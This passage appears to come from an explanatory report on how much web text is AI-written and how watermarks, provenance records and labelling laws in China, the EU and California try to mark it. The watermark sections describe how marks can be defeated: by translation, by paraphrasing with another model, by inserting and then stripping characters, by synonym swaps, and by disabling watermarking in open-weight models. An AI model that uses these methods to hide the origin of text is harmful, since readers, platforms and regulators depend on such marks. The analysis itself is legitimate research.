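Estimates also depend on the kind of page sampled. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* attributes most of the difference between Pew's and Graphite's figures to this, since Pew included forums, homepages and category pages, where people have less reason to use AI. Graphite has the highest figure of the four despite using the strictest definition, which counts an article only if AI wrote or assisted with most of it. Detector error explains little of this, because Graphite's three detectors wrongly flagged under 2 percent of articles from before ChatGPT and missed about 1 percent of articles that Graphite generated as a test. However, the test articles came straight from a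 model, and text that a person has reworked may be harder to detect.

News outlets have overinterpreted Graphite's numbers in both directions. TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds* applied an earlier count of new English articles to the whole internet, while Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* took the later plateau as a sign that a feared takeover had not happened. But AI's share of the whole web can keep growing while its share of new articles stays level, because new pages are still far more likely than old ones to be AI-written. Visokay and colleagues found that this growth has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since. A plateau at half of new articles doesn't easily explain the acceleration, so AI text is probably also spreading on pages that Graphite leaves out, such as small-business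 sites.

The four studies are not fully independent, because all of them used some version of Pangram's detector. If the detector misses some kinds of AI-written text, all four studies probably missed them too.

### Why two studies of English pages disagree

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8 percent of English-only pages are AI-written, more than three times Pew's 10 percent, although both used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. The main reason for the gap seems to be that the teams gave the detector different text. Visokay and colleagues stripped out menus, footers and other clutter, and kept a page only if at least 500 characters of main text remained. This removed about 42 percent of captures, including login and navigation pages. Pew kept every page and gave the detector all the text on it, so the detector could miss a short AI-written product description among menu items.

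Visokay and colleagues calculate that without this clean-up, the same detector would flag 13 to 19 percent of English pages. Pew's figure of 10 percent is below this range, although they write that the range "brackets" it, so some of the gap remains unexplained. At the current rate of growth, the month between the two samples accounts for less than one percentage point. The cut-off for flagging a page probably matters more. Pew chose its cut-off to match Pangram's commercial detector and flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5 percent. A stricter cut-off causes fewer false alarms but misses more AI text, and Pew did not correct for what it missed.

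The higher figure better describes pages with substantial text, and Pew's better describes everything a crawler collects. But the published margin on the overall 24 percent, 22.9 to 24.4, is too narrow. The second detector, Binoculars, performed little better than chance on real web pages, so the estimate depends heavily on Open Pangram. No pages from after 2022 are known to be free of AI text, so it is also hard to tell a rise in AI writing from a rise in false positives. The main model used by Visokay and colleagues assumes that the detectors' accuracy changed once, after 2021. When they assumed no change, the estimate rose to 27.7 percent. In a small pilot that let the false-positive rate keep drifting, the estimate ended between 9 and 22 percent. The pilot also produced an implausible late decline in AI text, so the main model is preferable, but the true uncertainty is still several percentage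 points wider than the published margin.

### Where the AI text is, and who sees it

AI text is most common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six groups by PageRank, a score that rises when many well-linked sites link to a domain. In August 2026, 11.6 percent of pages in the top group contained AI text, compared with 27.5 percent in the bottom group. The top group has only about 900 domains, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The bottom two groups contain 99 percent of domains, including the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. They account for nearly four fifths of the growth in AI text since 2021.

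AI-written pages are also far more common on commercial sites than on those of public institutions, making up an estimated 29.5 percent of .com pages and about 6 percent of .edu and .gov pages. Bestvater and colleagues found the same ordering, but with lower percentages. An estimated 17 percent of pages with no English were AI-written. This estimate is weak because Open Pangram detected only 36 percent of the AI text in a multilingual test, which covered only some of those pages' languages.

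A count of pages overstates how much AI-written text people encounter if they mostly visit well-known sites. PageRank allows a rough correction, since it can be read as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on each domain. Weighting the six groups by their average PageRank shares since 2019 gives a figure between 16 and 21 percent. But most people find pages through search engines and social feeds, and Common Crawl doesn't cover much of social media.

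There is little good evidence on how AI articles perform in search. Graphite, citing a separate study of its own, reports that they largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT, and suggests that publishers stopped increasing their output of AI articles for this reason. It did not compare the traffic that AI and human articles receive, though it suspects that AI articles get less. Even if the finding is right, AI articles could rank poorly because they appear on new or obscure sites, which would rank badly whoever wrote the articles. AI articles that rarely appear in search overall could also still be prominent in data voids like the one around the Apollo-9 wristband.

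### The 57 percent figure

*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a collection of 6.4 billion sentences, each with at least one translation elsewhere on the web. Of these sentences, 57.1 percent existed in three or more languages. This figure has been misread as the share of the web that is AI-generated. It describes only translated sentences, and most of the web is not in the collection. Just 9.4 percent of English sentences in the underlying crawls had any translation. The crawls date from December 2017 to February 2020, before ChatGPT was released, and the suspected source of the translations is ordinary translation software.

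The machine translation that Thompson and colleagues found is still a problem for smaller languages. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations were, which suggests that machines produced them. In the ten languages with the least text, a translated sentence had versions in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten largest. Much of this material seems to have started as low-quality English advice articles, such as tips for new boat owners, translated in bulk to earn advertising money. A model trained on the web in one of these languages may learn from many bad translations, even without counting what chatbots have added since.

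### Effects on diversity, tone and accuracy

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about the effects of AI text. They measured the share of AI text and several properties of the pages in 33 monthly samples, then checked whether each property changed with that share. As AI text increased, pages became more similar in meaning (a correlation of 0.47) and more positive in tone (0.56). The team found no significant fall in factual accuracy or stylistic diversity, and no significant change in links to other sites or repetitiveness. In the team's surveys of US adults, however, 83 percent agreed that individual writing styles are disappearing, and about 75 percent agreed that they encounter more false information as AI content spreads.

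Correlations over time are weak evidence of cause. AI text rose throughout the period, so anything else that rose with it, such as the share of shops among new websites, would produce a correlation too. Comparisons between individual pages are more convincing. Pages flagged as AI were about twice as positive as the others and 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning. But the two groups may differ in subject as well as authorship, since people probably use AI more for marketing than for obituaries. Similarity was low in both groups, at 0.07 for flagged pages and 0.05 for the others, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The results support some narrowing of the web's content, but they don't establish that AI caused all of it.

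The null results are even weaker evidence. With 33 data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.34 to count as significant, and a test of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about 60 percent of the time. For style, the measured correlation was 0.24, which is compatible with anything from no effect to a correlation above 0.5. The style measure was also crude, because it compared pages by their shared three-character sequences, which depend heavily on topic. Bestvater and colleagues counted specific writing habits and found clear changes among pages published since ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes became about twice as frequent, and the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction nearly tripled, though it remained rare.

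The accuracy test used even less data. Dolezal and colleagues had a model extract up to five factual claims from each page and recruited 50 people to check them. Each person checked five articles, so the test covered at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight for each month. A few errors could therefore change a month's result substantially. Checkers spent an average of 41 minutes on up to 25 claims, which isn't long enough to catch subtle mistakes. The test would probably have detected a collapse in accuracy, but it could easily have missed a moderate decline. A larger check that compared AI and human pages on the same subjects would be much more informative.

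### Wikipedia, scientific papers and Stack Overflow

Volunteers and moderators have to deal with the AI text that reaches the collections they maintain. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, found that the detector GPTZero flagged 5.4 percent of 2,909 English articles created in August 2024, or about 4.4 percent after they subtracted its false-positive rate. Flagged articles had fewer footnotes and links than other new articles. Of the 45 that a second detector also flagged, eight promoted businesses or other organisations and eight pushed a political view, but moderators or bots had already put warnings on most of the 45. AI use has probably grown since that count. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, used changes in word frequency to estimate that language models had modified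 up to 22 percent of the text in computer science abstracts by September 2024. The preprint server arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about double the monthly number two years earlier. From October 1 it limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the cap a stopgap and complained of "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. The extra papers aren't necessarily bad, but moderators have to screen them all.

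At Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the larger concern is that people have stopped contributing. New questions fell from around 200,000 a month in the mid-2010s to fewer than 5,000 by the end of 2025. The decline began well before ChatGPT, and other explanations include strict moderation that drove newcomers away and the number of common questions that already had answers. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) provides the best evidence that AI made it worse. The study compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 percent relative to these sites. The loss extended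 beyond beginners and poor questions, so it probably included material that others would have used. AI's share of the much larger fall since then is harder to estimate, because chatbots are now so widely available that few unaffected sites remain for comparison. Wikipedia may face a milder version of the problem. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8 percent in a year, and partly blamed AI answers in search engines. Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer new editors, though page views alone can't show whether that has happened.

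## Watermarks, provenance records and labelling laws

Detectors such as Pangram's infer from a page's wording whether a model wrote it. Developers can make detection easier by marking their models' output. A watermark is a statistical or hidden signal that a system adds to content while generating it, and that a matching test can find later. A provenance record is signed information attached to a file about where the file came from and how people edited it. China, the European Union and California have begun to require such marks since September 2025.

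### How a text watermark works

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, showed how to hide a signal in those draws:

1. The system runs the preceding token through a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for that token.
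2. That number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, for example of equal size.
3. The system adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
4. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities, then repeats the process with a new split.

Anyone who knows the hash function and the generator can rebuild the lists from the text alone and count the green tokens. A writer who doesn't know the lists will pick green about half the time, so 200 tokens should include about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.1. The z-score is the number of standard deviations above the expected count, so a text with 130 green tokens has z = 30/√50, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged a text when z exceeded 4, which in theory happens to about three unwatermarked texts in 100,000. When they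 tested 200-token passages from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the watermarked passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the test caught 98.4 percent of them.

Short texts provide much weaker evidence. A 40-token passage with the same proportion of green tokens has 26 where 20 are expected, so z is only 1.9, and about one human passage in 25 would have at least that many by chance. Predictable text is also hard to watermark. After "Barack", the model gives "Obama" such a high probability that the bonus hardly affects its choice, and a bonus large enough to change that choice would spoil the text. Most of the passages that the test missed were predictable, often because the model was reproducing memorised text.

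The theoretical error rate also assumes that each token's chance of being green is independent of the other tokens. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human article will gain a green token each time it repeats the name. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting a repeated pair only once. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), which proposes a rival method, found that the original test wrongly flagged text more often than its formula predicts.

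### SynthID-Text

The green-list bonus makes some words more common than they would otherwise be. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, can avoid this by changing only the source of the randomness. It draws a set of candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them, with a secret key and the last few tokens deciding each match. Averaged over all possible keys, every word keeps its original chance of selection. Anyone with the key can still check whether a text contains more tournament winners than chance would produce. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares the idea to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random, but someone who knows pi could recognise the sequence. SynthID-Text also has a second mode, which gives up a little text quality for a stronger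 signal, according to a Nature Asia summary.

Google DeepMind tested the watermark's quality-preserving mode on live Gemini traffic. It found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between responses with the watermark and those without, across about 20 million responses. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't noticeably annoy users, but the test didn't measure how often the detector still works after people edit the text and post it online.

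Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini, and Anthropic adopted a version of it for Claude in August 2026. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed supported models from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, although some older ones may not mark text reliably if a developer changes their sampling settings. The Claude watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic had no lasting way to limit it to Europe. On December 2 the French developer Mistral published its own method. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91 to 95 percent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

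### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI had a text watermark for years before it used one. An August update to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) described the method as highly accurate and resistant even to paraphrasing. But a user could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking for a special character between all the words and then deleting it. OpenAI also feared that a watermark would stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language.

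The company seems to have had a commercial reason as well. Willison (2024) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on the company's internal documents. In April 2023, people surveyed around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one, but nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. A legal duty that covers every large provider removes most of that disadvantage.

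OpenAI eventually changed its position because of EU law. On October 5, 2026, its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* announced a watermark called textGrain, but described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company planned to add the watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU over the following weeks. It is off by default for business customers elsewhere, who can switch it on.

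In some earlier watermarks, the key and the preceding words completely determined the next word, so a user who asked for a second answer might get the same one again. TextGrain limits how far a key can push each choice. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊晓丽, 2026) gives the example of a model that is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half the keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 percent and the other half lower it to 30 percent, so the average across keys is still 50 percent and the choice remains partly random under any key.

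OpenAI's own tests show that its text watermark is fragile. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that, at a target false-positive rate of 1 percent, the detector found about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and 95 percent of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics. In another test on 400-token passages, replacing 10 percent of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92 to 66 percent, and replacing 25 percent cut it to 17 percent.

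Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that a 1,000-token text would still be easy to detect after an expert attacker changed 200 tokens, but they assumed that every token in the original text came from the watermark's green list. Practical watermarks are weaker because they have to preserve the quality of the writing, so ordinary editing damages them more.

### Content Credentials

Images, audio and video can also carry a provenance record. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that calls these records Content Credentials. The software that makes a file records which tool produced it and what was done to it, and adds a hash that serves as a fingerprint of the contents. It then signs the record with a private key, usually the software company's. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry.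 Checking software verifies the signature against the signer's certificate and recomputes the fingerprint.

A valid signature proves that the key holder issued the record and that nobody has altered the record or the signed content since. It doesn't prove that a picture is truthful, since a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a staged scene. It also doesn't establish who or what made the content. A file may carry a Claude credential only because somebody used Claude to convert it from another format.

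Removing a provenance record is much easier than forging one. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that a record can be destroyed by changes such as uploading, resizing, taking a screenshot or converting the file format. If a platform strips the record from an image, the next viewer has no sign that it ever existed. OpenAI therefore also puts a SynthID watermark in the pixels, which is more likely to survive a screenshot. If its public checking tool finds neither signal, the result is inconclusive. Provenance records do little for ordinary web text, because copying a paragraph does not copy the file's metadata.

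Adoption was patchy before the Western laws took effect. The Substack writer mvidmar cites an analysis of 50 widely used AI systems in which 38 percent marked their output adequately and 8 percent labelled deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). The share of content with marks may have been higher, because the analysis counted systems and a few popular ones produce much of the content.

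### Three labelling laws

China's rules have been in force the longest. The China Internet Information Office's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued jointly by four government bodies, took effect on September 1, 2025, along with a national standard for the format of the labels, GB 45438-2025. The Measures distinguish labels that users can clearly perceive from labels embedded in a file's data. As CCTV explained, a chatbot or writing service must put a notice in the text or prominently around it. The embedded label goes in the file's metadata and must include the provider's name or code and a content number.

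Platforms must check for these labels. If the metadata identifies a post as synthetic, the platform must tell viewers so. If only the user declares it, the platform marks the post as possibly synthetic, and if the platform only finds traces of generation, it marks the post as suspected. Users must declare synthetic content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. These duties cover more of the chain from model to reader than the European or Californian ones do so far. But the Measures don't require a watermark in the wording of a text, so a few paragraphs copied from a chatbot can easily end up without either label.

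Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers, which supply AI systems, to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick. Deployers, which use the systems, must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They do not have to disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

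A voluntary code shows companies how to comply. It combines signed metadata with hidden watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Anthropic counts about 190 signatories. Information Age lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that agreed to the rules, and notes an exception for very short text.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law gave providers of older systems until December 2 to add machine-readable marks. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) points out that this extension did not apply to deployers. Material generated before August 2 does not have to be labelled retroactively, according to Ropes & Gray, so most of the synthetic text already on the web will stay unmarked.

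The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) requires providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and supply a free detection tool. It does not cover text. The California Legislature (2025) postponed the law's start from January to August 2, 2026. According to the official digest reprinted in BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*, large platforms must check what they distribute for standard provenance data from January 2027, and new cameras and other recording devices must offer to embed it from 2028. Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation, while Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum EU fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

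| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notable exemptions | Provider may omit the visible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility; provider keeps logs for six months | Light editing of a user's own material; public-interest text under human editorial control | Smaller providers; services offering only professionally made games, films or television |
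| Penalties | Those in existing laws | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation |
| In force in December 2026 | Everything, since September 2025 | Everything, with the last extension ending on December 2 | Provider duties only |

There is little public evidence of how well labelling works in China, despite more than a year of enforcement. The law firm Linklaters mentions the regulator's 2025 "Qinglang" ("clear and bright") campaigns to clean up online content. These indicate that the government takes enforcement seriously, but not what share of synthetic posts carry labels. An auditor could estimate that share by generating posts with a range of Chinese services, uploading them to the main platforms and recording which labels survive. Nobody appears to have published such an audit.

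The Apollo-9 broadcast aired six months after the Measures took effect, but it can't fill the gap, because the Measures didn't require labels on the planted articles if people wrote them.

### Are readers less likely to be misled?

A watermark or label is evidence of how a page was produced, but readers mostly need to know whether the page is true. The Pravda network mainly republishes propaganda written by people, so even a perfect watermark on all AI text would leave much of the network's content unmarked. An accurate news report translated by Claude would be watermarked, because Claude generated every word.

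Readers can't check most text watermarks themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their text detectors to approved groups such as researchers and fact-checkers, partly because a public tool would lead to false accusations. The benefit to readers therefore depends on search engines and platforms checking for watermarks and displaying the results.

Marks are also easy to avoid. A text watermark is applied by the software that picks each token, and someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) controls that software and can switch the watermark off. The EU's rule on public-interest text seems well suited to AI content farms, but their operators can claim editorial control, and many hide who they are. Labels could also mislead readers who come to assume that anything unlabelled is authentic. They are more useful for images, because a news organisation can publish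 a signed record of a genuine photograph and readers have a reason to check it.

Mixed authorship makes text watermarks harder to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up their own drafts could get them marked as AI text. Anthropic replies that the watermark affects only words that Claude chooses, so a light proofread leaves little to detect. That doesn't protect people who write in their first language and have Claude translate the result, because Claude chooses the words in the translation. OpenAI worried about a similar group in 2024.

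### Is training data easier to clean?

The case for watermarks is stronger for filtering training data. A developer holds its own key and can scan billions of pages without giving anyone else access to the detector. It can also tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a classroom, because a false-positive rate of 1 percent removes 1 percent of the human text, a small loss in a large corpus.

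Even partial marking could help. Suppose that 24 percent of the pages in a crawl are AI-written, as Visokay and colleagues estimate for the web, and that half of those carry a watermark the developer can test for. If the test catches 60 percent of the watermarked pages and wrongly removes 1 percent of all other pages, the synthetic share falls to about 18 percent. In the simplified setting of Dohmatob and colleagues, the extra error grows with the square of the synthetic share, so it would fall by more than 40 percent. Brookings makes a similar argument about marking in general, saying that a realistic aim is to make evasion hard enough that most AI content can be identified.

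Less than half of AI text probably carries a testable watermark today. Most of the AI text on the web predates watermarks, and each company's detector recognises only text marked with that company's key. Developers would have to share detectors to remove one another's output from their training data, and they would still miss text from open-weight models that don't add watermarks. Detectors are most likely to miss text that is short, factual or heavily edited. In languages with little online text, a watermark filter could also discard useful AI translations of human work.

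Watermarks may also help developers find contamination after training. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for the same pattern, which a statistical test can detect in the model's output. The test worked with high confidence even when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. These experiments used fine-tuning, and the trace would probably be weaker after pretraining on a web-sized corpus where watermarked pages are rare and use many different keys.
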